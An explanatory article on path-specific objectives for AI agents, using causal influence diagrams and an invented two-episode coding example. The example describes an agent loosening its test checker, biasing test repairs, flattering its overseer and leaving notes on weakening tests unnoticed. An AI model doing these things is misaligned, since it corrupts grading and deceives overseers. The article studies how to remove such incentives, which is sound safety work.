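# Path-specific objectives that give an AI agent no reward for influencing its own training and oversight

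## Drawing a training loop as a causal graph

Path-specific objectives are a way of training AI agents so that some of an agent's effects bring it no reward. An agent can usually raise its reward in ways its developers didn't have in mind. A programming agent can write better code, but it can also weaken the tests that score the code, win the favour of the person who reviews it, or leave behind records that shape the next version of the agent. Ordinary training reinforces all of these behaviours, because it depends on the size of the reward and not on how the agent got it. Under a path-specific objective, developers first draw a graph of what influences what, then mark some of the routes from action to reward as allowed, and reward the action only for its effects through those routes.

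Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, gave the method its general form. They combined influence diagrams, which decision analysts have used since the 1970s, with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect, including his 2001 definition of an effect carried along chosen paths. Their running example is a system that recommends content and gets more clicks by making its users' tastes more predictable. It is hard to write a reward for the tastes people ought to have, so they proposed removing any gain from shifting tastes. A similar worry arises for agents whose work outlasts a single task, but people want most good work to last, and an objective that ignored every lasting effect would ignore the useful ones too.

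### Policies, rewards, episodes and updates

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, given what it has seen and done so far. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate these terms with a shop's inventory. Each day a manager sees whether the stock is full, decides whether to buy more, and earns a profit. Errors and price swings aside, the profit comes from buying when stock is low and not buying when it is full. Buying today also fills the shelves for tomorrow, so an action affects reward both immediately and through the state of the world it leaves behind.

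For an agent built on a language model, the policy is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to its input. An episode is one bounded run of a task, after which the training system computes rewards and may update the model. A training update changes the weights using the records and rewards of past episodes, and tends to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The next episode then runs on the new weights.

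Textbook environments often reset between episodes, as when chess pieces return to their starting squares. Even if nothing else persists, an action in one episode can affect later ones through the training update, which is meant to carry information between episodes. In practical work, other things also persist: the files the agent edited, the program that scores them, and the overseer, with its memory of how the last job went. The overseer is the person, model or process that judges the agent's actions and can correct it.

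### A coding agent with two episodes

The following case and its numbers are invented. A coding agent works on a software repository for one episode. The repository carries over to a second episode, where the agent, which may have been updated by then, gets a new task in the same code. A shared checker, a set of automated tests that the agent can edit, grades both episodes from 0 to 1. In the first episode, the agent has four options.

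| Action in episode 1 | Reward in episode 1 | Reward in episode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Quick patch | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lasting refactor | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Loosen the checker | 0.6 | 1.0 (0.3 with the checker intact) |

If the agent does nothing, the old code still passes some tests. The quick patch solves the first task but doesn't help with the second. A refactor reorganises the code without changing what it does. It takes time, which lowers the first reward, but it makes the second task easy. The agent that loosens the checker spends part of the first episode on a modest fix, worth 0.6, and the rest editing the tests so that they accept any code. That edit takes effect only after the first episode has been graded, and it raises the second episode's reward from 0.3 to 1.0.

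### Seeing and doing

Pearl's structural causal models provide a language for cause and effect that can separate the routes by which these rewards arise. Such a model has variables inside it and background variables outside it. It also has a probability distribution over the background variables and a function for each inside variable, which computes that variable's value from its direct causes and its own background noise. All the randomness is in the background variables, so their values determine the values of all the others. In the coding example, the state of the repository in episode 2 is a function of its state at the end of episode 1, what the agent does in episode 2, and noise, such as a colleague's commit.

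The do-intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the function for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves every other function unchanged. The notation $Y_x$ stands for the value that another variable *Y* takes under this intervention.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a sprinkler and a lawn to show how intervening on a variable differs from observing it. The sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy with probability 90% when it is on and 10% when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass should therefore be 90% confident that the sprinkler is on. Someone who lays healthy turf, which is do(grass = healthy), learns nothing about the sprinkler and should stay at 50%. Turning the sprinkler on does give healthy grass with probability 90%, because an intervention on a cause can change its effect, while an intervention on the effect leaves the cause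 as it was.

The difference matters for anyone who learns from logs. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments, A and B, where a patient's age, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, affects both the prescription and the outcome. Doctors give B to everyone below 0.8 and A to the rest. Patients on A recover if their age is below 0.4, while patients on B recover only if it is below some lower limit, say 0.2. The clinic's records then show a 25% recovery rate for B and no recoveries for A. Yet 40% of patients would recover if everyone received A, compared with 20% if everyone received B. The better treatment looks worthless because the doctors reserve it for the oldest patients. A log of an agent's episodes can mislead in the same way if the episodes in which the agent touched the checker were the ones with harder tasks.

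A third kind of question is about what would have happened instead. Answering it requires full structural functions, because a causal graph with probabilities is not enough. Carey gives a second model of the lawn, in which some lawns need the sprinkler, some thrive regardless and the rest fail regardless. If the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, every intervention on the sprinkler or the grass gives the same probabilities in both models. But the models differ on whether a lawn that is in fact healthy would be healthy with the sprinkler switched on. The probability is 90% in the original model and 100% in the second. The definition of an incentive below involves a question of this type.

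### Decisions, utilities and everything else

A causal influence diagram is a graph without cycles that has three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes stand for the quantities whose sum the agent maximises, which in reinforcement learning are the rewards that count toward its objective. Chance nodes, which later papers call structure nodes, stand for all the other variables. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent can observe that variable when it chooses.

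*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. Physical activity is a chance node with arrows to fitness and to the step count on a tracker. The only information link runs from the step count to the recommendation, because the program cannot observe physical activity directly.

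Such a diagram shows only which variables directly influence which. Adding the functions and the background distribution gives a structural causal influence model, which is a structural causal model with the decision's function left unspecified. A policy supplies that function. Every variable then has a probability distribution, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utilities.

A training loop, being a loop, does not fit into a graph without cycles. The remedy is to unroll it, with a separate node for each variable in each episode. For the coding agent the decision is the action in episode 1, the utilities are Reward 1 and Reward 2, and these paths lead from one to the others:

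- Through the code: Action 1 → Code 1 → Reward 1, and onward as Action 1 → Code 1 → Code 2 → Reward 2, because the repository persists.
- Through the checker: Action 1 → Checker 2 → Reward 2. The version that grades episode 1 is out of the action's reach, so it has no arrow from Action 1.
- Through the overseer's opinion: Action 1 → Opinion → Reward 2. The overseer reads the record of the first episode and, depending on the impression it makes, may look more or less hard at the grade in the second.
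- Through logged data: Action 1 → Log → Weights 2 → Action 2 → Code 2 → Reward 2. The log stores what the agent did, the training update turns the log into new weights, and the new weights decide how the agent acts next time.

The log also stores the first reward, so the graph needs an arrow from Reward 1 to Log. Some papers forbid arrows out of utility nodes. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues allow them because the ban makes some sequential problems awkward to draw, and a training loop is one such problem.

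Action 2 is also the agent's choice, but the incentive defined below applies to a single decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to handle this in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. The first treats the whole policy, across all steps, as one decision, but then one can't tell which action an incentive applies to. The second holds all decisions but one to fixed policies, which is unrealistic wherever those policies would adapt. Farquhar and colleagues take the second approach. When they evaluate an action, they assume that the later steps follow the policy the agent currently expects to follow. A training loop requires one change to this approach, because the later policy depends on the earlier action through the update. The unrolled graph shows that dependence with its own arrows, and Action 2 becomes a chance node for the action that the episode 2 weights produce in the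 situation.

### The control incentive

The graph can show which variables an agent stands to gain from influencing. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if, roughly, it can change its utility by influencing *X*. This concept comes from *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

The exact definition uses a nested hypothetical, which *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and both the online lecture and attendance affect test results. Now suppose the lecture is not online, but attendance drops to what it would have been if the lecture were online. The test results in this mixed situation isolate the part of the decision's effect that runs through attendance. More generally, $X_d$ is the value that *X* would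 take under an alternative decision *d*, and $U_{X_d}$ is the total utility when *X* has that value but the agent's actual decision still affects the world in every other way.

There is then a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some situation $\mathrm{pa}_D$ that the agent might observe when it decides, and some alternative decision *d*, such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,\right] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,\right].$$

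The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from behaving optimally. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect if *X* alone behaved as though the agent had chosen *d*. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this using two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through *X* and one that affects it through everything else. The incentive exists if changing the copy that acts through *X* changes the utility.

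An agent has a control incentive over a variable only if it can influence the variable and would gain by doing so. The lecturer would do better with fewer students off sick, but has no control incentive over illness because nothing the lecturer decides makes students sick or well. Optimal behaviour can also change a variable as a side effect that brings the agent no gain, and the agent has no control incentive over that variable either.

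Applying the formula requires all the functions in the model, and nobody has them for a real training loop. *Agent Incentives* gives a test that needs only the graph. A control incentive on *X* is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. *X* can be the last node on the path, so the utility node itself passes the test.

The first half of the proof covers graphs with no directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. If no directed path leads from the decision to *X*, then *X* is the same under every decision, so $X_d$ equals *X* and the two sides of the formula are equal. If no directed path leads from *X* to a utility node, changing *X* doesn't change the utility, so the two sides are again equal. Both results hold whatever the functions are. For the other half, suppose the graph does have a directed path from the decision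 through *X* to a utility node. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and let everything else be 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the optimal policy picks 1 and gets a utility of 1. If *X* is instead held at the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility is 0. The two sides differ, so at least one model with that graph has the incentive.

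The second half guarantees a control incentive only in at least one model. A missing path therefore proves that there is no control incentive, but a path shows only that one is possible, because the real functions may be constant where the arrows suggest an influence. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) uses the word "possibly" for this reason when it infers an incentive to shift people's preferences from a diagram of a recommender. This limitation is tolerable for safety work because the desired guarantee is that the agent gains nothing by influencing the checker, and a graph can support that guarantee without anyone knowing the functions.

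### Which variables the coding agent gains from influencing

Suppose first that both rewards count. Every variable on the four paths then lies between Action 1 and a utility node, so the graph does not rule out a control incentive on any of them. These variables are the code in both episodes, the second episode's checker, the overseer's opinion, the log, the later weights and the later action.

Now suppose that only Reward 1 counts. Reward 2 still occurs, but it is no longer a utility node, so the only remaining path from an action to utility is Action 1 → Code 1 → Reward 1. The agent may therefore have a control incentive on the code at the end of the first episode and, trivially, on the first reward. It cannot have one on the checker, the opinion, the log or the weights, whatever functions relate the variables in the graph.

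The example includes numbers, so we can apply the formula to it. Loosening the checker is the best action when both rewards count, with a total of 1.6 against 1.5 for the refactor, but the quick patch is best, with 0.8, when only the first reward counts. The table below takes doing nothing as the alternative decision *d* and gives the change in utility when one variable alone behaves as though the agent had done nothing. It assumes the overseer lets every grade stand.

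| Variable | Both rewards count | Only the first reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code at the end of episode 1 | 1.6 falls to 1.3: incentive | 0.8 falls to 0.3: incentive |
| Checker in episode 2 | 1.6 falls to 0.9: incentive | No path |
| Code in episode 2 | Path, but no change | No path |
| Overseer's opinion | Path, but no change | No path |
| Log and later weights | Path, but no change | No path |

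The three entries that read "path, but no change" show that a path alone does not establish an incentive. The overseer's opinion makes no difference here only because of the assumption that grades stand. If a favourable impression moved the second reward by even 0.05, the agent would have an incentive to influence the opinion, even though the graph would be the same.

More surprisingly, the agent has no incentive to influence the code in episode 2. The definition considers optimal policies, and with the checker unlocked, the optimal policy loosens it. The tests then pass everything, so neither the quality of the later code nor the later weights affect the reward. With the checker locked, the agent would gain from leaving good code behind. The refactor would be the best action, with a reward of 1.5, which would fall to 0.9 if the repository were instead in the state it has after doing nothing.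 In this example, leaving the checker unlocked therefore removes a good incentive as well as adding a bad one.

These verdicts depend on two details of how one draws the loop. The first is when the edited tests take effect. If they already graded the first episode, there would be a path from Action 1 through the checker to Reward 1, and ignoring the second reward would not remove it.

The other choice is what to call the agent. Carey considers a system that uses Q-learning, a method that learns to predict how much reward each action will bring in each state and then picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose the system runs for two time steps. If the whole system is drawn as an agent that maximises reward, the state between the steps lies on a path to its utility. If only the inner part that picks the action is drawn as the agent, its utility is the prediction. The state between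 the steps lies on no path to that utility, so the graph shows no control incentive. The machine is the same in both drawings, and its influence on that state can be just as finely tuned to reward. The claim that only the first reward counts for the coding agent is therefore a claim about the whole training process, including any component that has learned to forecast later rewards and credits the first action with its forecasts.

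If the claim does hold, the agent no longer gains from loosening the checker, but it also no longer gains from choosing the refactor over the quick patch. The refactor's advantage is the 0.9 it earns in the second episode. On the first reward alone, it earns 0.6 and the quick patch earns 0.8. The refactor raises Reward 2 through the code, and loosening the checker raises it through the checker, so removing Reward 2 from the objective removes both incentives.

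## Which lasting effects are intended and which are illegitimate

How long an effect lasts doesn't determine whether it is legitimate, because most of what people want from a coding agent lasts, and so does tampering. Working code stays in the repository, documentation helps the next reader, and notes from one run can help a later run avoid repeating a mistake. But a loosened test suite keeps passing bad code until somebody notices, and an overseer who has come to trust the agent too much may go on doing so for years.

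A path-specific objective can treat the refactor and the loosened checker differently by allowing the path through the code and blocking the path through the checker. But developers have to decide which paths to block, and they need a criterion for deciding. They could ask which variable an effect passes through, whether the agent uses the effect as a means, whether the effect breaks conditions that the designers assumed, or whether the variable is delicate (defined below). Each criterion works on some cases and fails on others.

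Blocking a path, for whatever reason, does not forbid an action. The agent can still edit the checker, but it gets no reward from the edit's effect on later grades.

### The variable an effect passes through

The simplest way to separate intended effects from illegitimate ones is to list which variables the agent may be rewarded for influencing. Farquhar and colleagues did this for a content recommender that has lasting effects on both what users like and how often they come back. Both effects bring more clicks later. The researchers blocked the path through users' tastes and allowed the path through loyalty, assuming that it is wrong to try to shift people's tastes but fine to build loyalty with a good service. A similar list for the coding agent would allow the code and block the checker, the overseer's opinion, the log and the later weights.

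A list of variables like this covers even tricks that nobody has thought of. An agent might corrupt a checker in many ways, but all of them change the checker, so blocking that variable covers them all. But the same variable also carries good effects. The agent changes the checker whether it loosens it or fixes a bug in it, and it changes the overseer's opinion whether it flatters the overseer or points out a real flaw.

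### Means and side effects

Another approach is to look at the role an effect plays in the agent's choice. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. Bob intended to get the money, because he would not want to light the fire if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He would still want to light it if the car were certain to burn anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

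Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, gave the definition on which Farquhar and colleagues build. Suppose the agent does *a*. Let REF(*a*) be a set of alternatives to compare it with, and let $O_a$ be the values that a set of variables *O* would take under *a*. The agent intends to affect the variables in *O* if some alternative becomes at least as good as *a* once it comes with those values for free,

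$$\max_{a' \in \mathrm{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}\left[U_{a',\,O_a}\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[U_a\right],$$

and no smaller part of *O* would be enough. The definition compares choices, so it applies to any system that picks actions for their expected utility, whatever goes on inside it.

The coding agent that loosens the checker earns 1.6 over the two episodes. If the second episode's tests were going to be loose anyway, the quick patch would earn 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, and the agent would switch to it. The agent therefore intends to affect the checker. If the overseer would hold the same opinion whatever the agent did, no alternative would earn more than 1.5 and the agent would not switch, so any change in that opinion is a side effect.

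Which effects count as intended depends on the set of alternatives. If the only alternative is to do nothing, doing nothing with a loose checker scores only 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. It reaches 1.6 only if the modest fix to the code also happens without the agent's action, so on this comparison the agent intends to affect both the code and the checker. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner often use the default action as the comparison, but they accept that people may disagree about the right model.

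If the checker is locked, the refactor becomes the best action, with a total reward of 1.5. But if the later code were going to be well organised anyway, the quick patch would earn more, 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. By the same definition, the agent therefore intends the lasting improvement to the code, just as it intended the loose checker. Intention alone cannot distinguish good lasting work from tampering, because both can be means to a later reward.

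The criterion can excuse side effects. Farquhar and colleagues built a small simulation of an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent that gets no credit for moving the person takes the long path, but if the person has ended up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short one. It adapts to where the person is but has no incentive to move them. Similarly, a coding agent whose good work happens to impress the overseer has done nothing wrong, and it doesn't need to be trained to avoid impressing the overseer.

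Ward and colleagues proved that the same causal-graph test applies to intention in this sense and to control incentives. Carey extended the result to a variant of intention based on what the agent would lose without its influence. Cutting every path through a variable therefore removes both the intention and the control incentive.

The definition has two weak points. First, it counts the loss of Alice's car in Bob's fire as unintended, even though the car was almost certain to burn. Ward and colleagues note that a broader legal notion, indirect intent, does include near-certain side effects. Second, the verdict depends on how one draws the model. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits one person and so stops before it reaches five others. Whoever pulls the lever intends the death if a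 single variable covers both the collision and the death, but intends only the collision if the two have separate variables. A developer could therefore get an intended harm classified as a side effect by adding a variable to the model.

### Conditions the designers assumed

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines tampering with a reward function in terms of the conditions designers rely on. A reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a reward, and designers hope it will, at least eventually, reward the task they have in mind. This depends on conditions such as the agent not rewriting the program or interfering with the feedback that trains it. The paper calls these the intended-RF (reward function) conditions. An agent tampers with the reward function if its influence makes one of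 them fail.

One example is a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects it, and the agent can also change the settings itself by standing on two other squares. The agent must not avoid the user or stand on those two squares. An agent that simply maximises reward changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects them all. Avoiding the user would also be tampering, even if every setting stayed the same, because the designers were relying on the correction.

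The same idea applies to the reward function's inputs. Designers expect these to vary somewhat, since a robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows. But an agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over the lens has changed the relation between the camera and the world beyond what the designers intended.

For the coding agent, designers might assume that broken code fails the tests, that the overseer sees a full record, and that only reviewed changes reach the tests. Loosening the checker violates these assumptions but the refactor does not, so this criterion distinguishes the two actions, which intention could not do. It also allows a good change to the checker.

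Its weakness is that designers rarely write all their conditions down. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that an environment's states, actions and rewards aren't enough to determine whether an agent has tampered, because the answer also depends on what people treat as the reward function and what they assumed about it. A list of conditions can also leave out things that matter more than accuracy, such as how the agent treats its user. They also warn that an agent that gains by learning what its user wants might forcefully interrogate the user. This would be wrong even if the answers made the reward more accurate.

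### Delicate variables

The last criterion asks what kind of variable is at stake. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily do harm through it. They give five reasons why a variable may be subtle:

- Not ordered: its values may have no proper ranking, or it may be unethical to write one down. An overseer's political and moral views are an example.
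- Vague: a ranking may exist that designers can't be trusted to describe. An overseer can trust an agent too little or too much, but few people could write a formula for the right amount.
- Unenforceable: the agent may be able to disable the reward. If the checker contains a penalty for editing the checker, one edit can remove the penalty too.
- Illegal: the law may ban a reward that designers could otherwise specify and enforce. Farquhar and colleagues mention the price of an asset, since deliberately moving it may be market manipulation. Training on users could meet a similar limit. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a prohibition on manipulative techniques that are used purposefully, which might cover a reward for steering users' decisions by such techniques.
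- Structural: designers may choose to keep roles apart, much as judges apply the law without regard to politics. If a separate monitor uses a test score to decide whether to deploy an agent, training the agent on that score would spoil it for the monitor.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate variable protects the variable only if it is also stable, which means that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Blocking paths therefore suits variables that withstand accidents but not deliberate attack. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable, which is manipulable but stable, to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places, but not when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. In another of their examples, having to type out a phrase to delete a repository prevents accidents but won't stop anyone who wants the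 repository gone, while a secret password helps against both.

A test suite is plausibly stable in this sense. An agent working on something else will seldom make every test accept everything by accident, though an agent aiming for this outcome may need only one line of code. An overseer's trust seems less stable, because the overseer may start checking less after months of good work, even if the agent has no interest in anyone's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem for recommenders. If the posts a user finds most interesting also radicalise that user, a system that aims only to show interesting posts will radicalise the user anyway.

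One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that one is stable. Farquhar and colleagues treat stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. They find it more plausible for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes the reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

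### Four hard cases

The table applies the criteria to the two clear cases and four harder ones. It assumes that later rewards count and that each effect raises them.

| Lasting effect | On the list of blocked variables? | Means to later reward? | Breaks the designers' conditions? | Delicate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactored code | No | Yes | No | No |
| Loosened checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
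| Repaired test | Yes | Yes | Not if the repair is correct and reviewed | Yes |
| Overseer persuaded by true evidence | Yes | Yes | Not if the evidence is representative | Yes |
| Notes for later instances | No | Yes | Not if they are open and about the task | Partly |
| Training data written as the task | Yes | Yes | Not if they teach only what was asked | Yes |

Suppose the checker has ten faulty tests, five that reject correct code and five that accept broken code. An agent that is rewarded for later grades has a reason to repair only the tests that are too strict. Each repair is correct and breaks no condition on its own, but together they bias the checker in the agent's favour. The path through later grades should therefore stay blocked, even though repairing tests is legitimate work. The agent then needs another reason to repair them. For example, a reviewer could judge each proposed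 repair, and the verdict could count as reward for the episode in which the agent proposed it.

Permission also affects whether a lasting effect is legitimate. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October update of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, added clearer guidance on authorization for side effects and on supporting human oversight and correction. An agent that edits its own grader without asking would fit poorly with this guidance, even if the edit improved the grader.

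When an agent's reward for repairs depends on a reviewer's opinion, that opinion is what needs protection. A reviewer should change their mind when the agent shows them a failing test, so blocking all influence on their opinion would defeat the purpose of having a reviewer. But requiring the agent's statements to be true is not enough. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It counts evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments as legitimate ways to change someone's beliefs, but it also counts technically true statements and selective emphasis as deception if they create a false impression.

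There is some evidence that AI agents can manipulate people's beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. Designers can easily create an incentive to do this by accident. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to change them, because its rewards tend to depend on what they do. Secrecy is a useful warning sign of manipulation, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* cautions that relying on it can backfire. An agent can also make a one-sided case openly.

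A workable rule is to let the overseer's beliefs about a piece of work affect the grade for that work, but to give the agent no later reward for the overseer's general goodwill towards it. The agent can still gain reward by influencing beliefs about the work, so the overseer should also choose what to inspect. Otherwise the agent could raise its grade by selecting the evidence.

Notes for later instances are easier to handle, because blocking other variables in the graph already separates many harmful notes from useful ones. Suppose a note warns that the date parser fails on leap years. Its benefit runs Action 1 → Notes → Action 2 → Code 2 → Reward 2, and every variable on that path is acceptable. If a note explains how to weaken the tests unnoticed, its benefit runs through the checker. Blocking every path through the checker removes the reward for the harmful note and keeps the reward for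 the useful one, so nobody has to grade notes by their content. This fails for a note that says the tests never try empty inputs, because a later instance can exploit that gap by writing worse code without touching the tests. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat this as gaming a flawed reward function, which they distinguish from tampering, and the remedy is a better checker. If notes also enter the training log, they affect the later weights as well, and that path should stay blocked.

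An agent that writes training data is asked to change a model's weights, the variable that developers would normally block. Suppose they ask it to write examples that teach a model to use a new database. If they block every path through the model's weights, the agent has no reason to write good examples. If they allow every path, it can also gain from examples that make the model grade the agent's work more leniently. The developers want the data to teach the assigned skill and nothing else, but "nothing else" is very hard to check, which makes the weights vague and therefore delicate.

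The defensible course is to give the agent credit only for how well a trial copy of the model handles databases and how well the data matches the assignment on review. The agent should earn no credit for how the trained model later treats the agent, its graders or its successors. Developers can also separate the roles by not letting an agent write training data for its own next version or for the model that grades it.

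### Why the choice is partly moral

In three of the hard cases, the list of variables and the test for delicacy favour blocking, while the designers' conditions would allow a well-made effect. The results differ because the judgements are made at different times. Blocking a variable is decided in advance, and it gives up some good effects to remove the reward for a whole class of bad ones. The designers' conditions allow a finer judgement, but someone must be able to tell at the time whether a sample of evidence is representative or slanted. The more capable the agent is compared with its overseer, the stronger the case for deciding in advance.

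Designers still have to decide what deserves protection, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Carey contrasts two worries about a content recommender. If the worry is that the system manipulates its users' tastes, blocking the path is the right response. Users can still discover new interests, and nobody has to say which interests are good. If the worry is that politically motivated creators are drawing users into extremism, blocking the path does little, because it gives the recommender no incentive to counter them. Designers could instead penalise any movement of users' views away from a baseline, but that would give the system an incentive to control those views. A company choosing between these designs has to decide whether it should concern itself with its users' opinions.

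Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the doctrine of double effect, under which an action is permissible if its good effects outweigh its bad ones, the agent intends the good effects, and the agent does not intend the bad ones as an end or a means. A path-specific objective can address bad effects that an agent would use as means. It does not weigh the harms that remain as side effects against the benefits, so developers must do that when deciding whether to deploy the agent.

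If an agent gets no reward for changing its overseer's general opinions, it has no reason to flatter the overseer, but it also has no reason to correct the overseer's mistakes about anything beyond the current job. Developers who block this path accept some uncorrected mistakes in exchange for less flattery, and those mistakes also affect everyone who relies on the overseer's judgement.

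## The path-specific objective, with a worked calculation

Once developers have decided which paths to block, they need to compute what an action is worth without those paths. The calculation still needs a value for a blocked variable such as the checker, because the second episode's tests must be in some state before they can grade anything. That value must not depend on what the agent actually did, so a path-specific objective takes it from a comparison case, a hypothetical run in which the agent takes some default action, such as doing nothing.

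### Pearl's path-specific effect

The method grew out of a problem in statistics. Birth-control pills may cause thrombosis (blood clots) by producing a chemical in the blood. They also prevent pregnancy, which makes thrombosis more likely, so the pill can raise the risk by one route and lower it by another. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* defines the effect along one route, roughly, as how much the outcome would change if only that route transmitted a change in the cause.

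To isolate the chemical route, researchers can hold pregnancy fixed and compare women who take the pill with women who don't. The pregnancy route is harder. If the model has a direct arrow from the pill to thrombosis, there is no variable on that arrow to hold fixed. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, got round this by switching off arrows instead of fixing variables. The procedure has four steps:

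1. Pick a reference value $x^*$ for the cause, and work out what every variable would be under it.
2. Choose the arrows along which the new value $x$ may act. All the others are blocked.
3. Set the cause to $x$ and recompute the variables in causal order. Along an allowed arrow, pass on the newly computed value. Along a blocked arrow, pass on the value from the reference run.
4. Subtract the outcome of the reference run from the outcome of this mixed run.

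In symbols, let $g$ be the set of allowed arrows, $\bar g$ the set of blocked ones and $u$ the background conditions. Each variable $V_i$ keeps its original function $f_i$, but some of that function's inputs come from the reference run:

$$V_i = f_i\big(\mathrm{pa}_i(g),\ \mathrm{pa}_i^*(\bar g),\ u\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i(g)$ denotes the new values of the direct causes that reach $V_i$ along allowed arrows, and $\mathrm{pa}_i^*(\bar g)$ denotes the reference values of the remaining direct causes.

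Pearl illustrates the rule with four variables. *X* affects *Z* and *W*, *Z* affects *W* and *Y*, and *W* affects *Y*. Suppose we want only the effect along the path *X* → *Z* → *W* → *Y*. This effect passes through both *Z* and *W*, so we can't isolate it by holding either of them fixed. Pearl leaves the functions general, so we'll choose simple ones: *z* = *x*, *w* = *z* + *x* and *y* = *z* + 2*w*. When *x* goes from 0 to 1, *z* becomes 1, *w* becomes 2 and *y* goes from 0 to 5. To find the effect along the chosen path, we compute *w* from the new *z* and the old *x*, which gives 1. We then compute *y* from this new *w* and the old *z*, which gives 2. The effect along this path is therefore 2, out of a total effect of 5.

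This calculation uses two values of *Z*, 1 for computing *W* and 0 for computing *Y*. In the coding example, the code would also have two values if the overseer formed an opinion of the agent by reading its code. Developers could allow the arrow from the code to the first reward and block the arrow from the code to the opinion. The reward would then depend on the code the agent wrote, and the opinion would depend on the code as it stood before the agent's work.

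Effects along separate paths don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose the coding agent could both refactor the code and loosen the checker in one episode. The second reward would rise from 0.3 to 1.0, a gain of 0.7. The effect through the code alone is 0.6, because refactored code scores 0.9 on intact tests, and the effect through the checker alone is 0.7. These sum to 1.3, more than the actual gain, because better code can't raise the grade once the tests accept everything. Pearl's calculation gives the agent 0.6 for the refactor, but developers who instead subtracted the checker's effect from the total would give it zero.

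### From an effect to an objective

Farquhar and colleagues turned this effect into a quantity for an agent to maximise. Their definition needs three choices: a graph $G'$ containing only the allowed arrows, a default action $\bar a$, and a policy $\pi$ that the agent expects to follow in later steps. For an action *a* and background conditions $\epsilon$, the path-specific objective is

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a,\bar a;\,\mathcal{U},\epsilon),$$

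where SE stands for Pearl's path-specific effect. It is the effect on total utility of choosing *a* instead of $\bar a$, carried only along the arrows in $G'$. The agent picks the action for which the expected value of this quantity is highest.

One of two forerunners, *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (2018), applied the idea to medicine. A drug can help through its chemistry, but it also affects how faithfully patients take it. The method chooses each patient's treatment by its chemical effect, holding adherence at the level it would have under a reference treatment. It covers a single decision, while Farquhar and colleagues allow many steps in which blocked and unblocked variables influence each other.

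The other forerunner, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, is a 2016 post in which the researcher Jessica Taylor formalised an idea of Chris Olah's. In its motivating case, which is close to the loosened checker, an AI should maximise its reward but ignore any effect it has through the source code of the program that computes the reward. Taylor draws one action from a distribution *d* to determine the blocked channel and a second action from a distribution *d′* to determine everything else. The agent's behaviour is optimal if the best choice of *d′* is *d*, so the comparison case is the agent's own behaviour.

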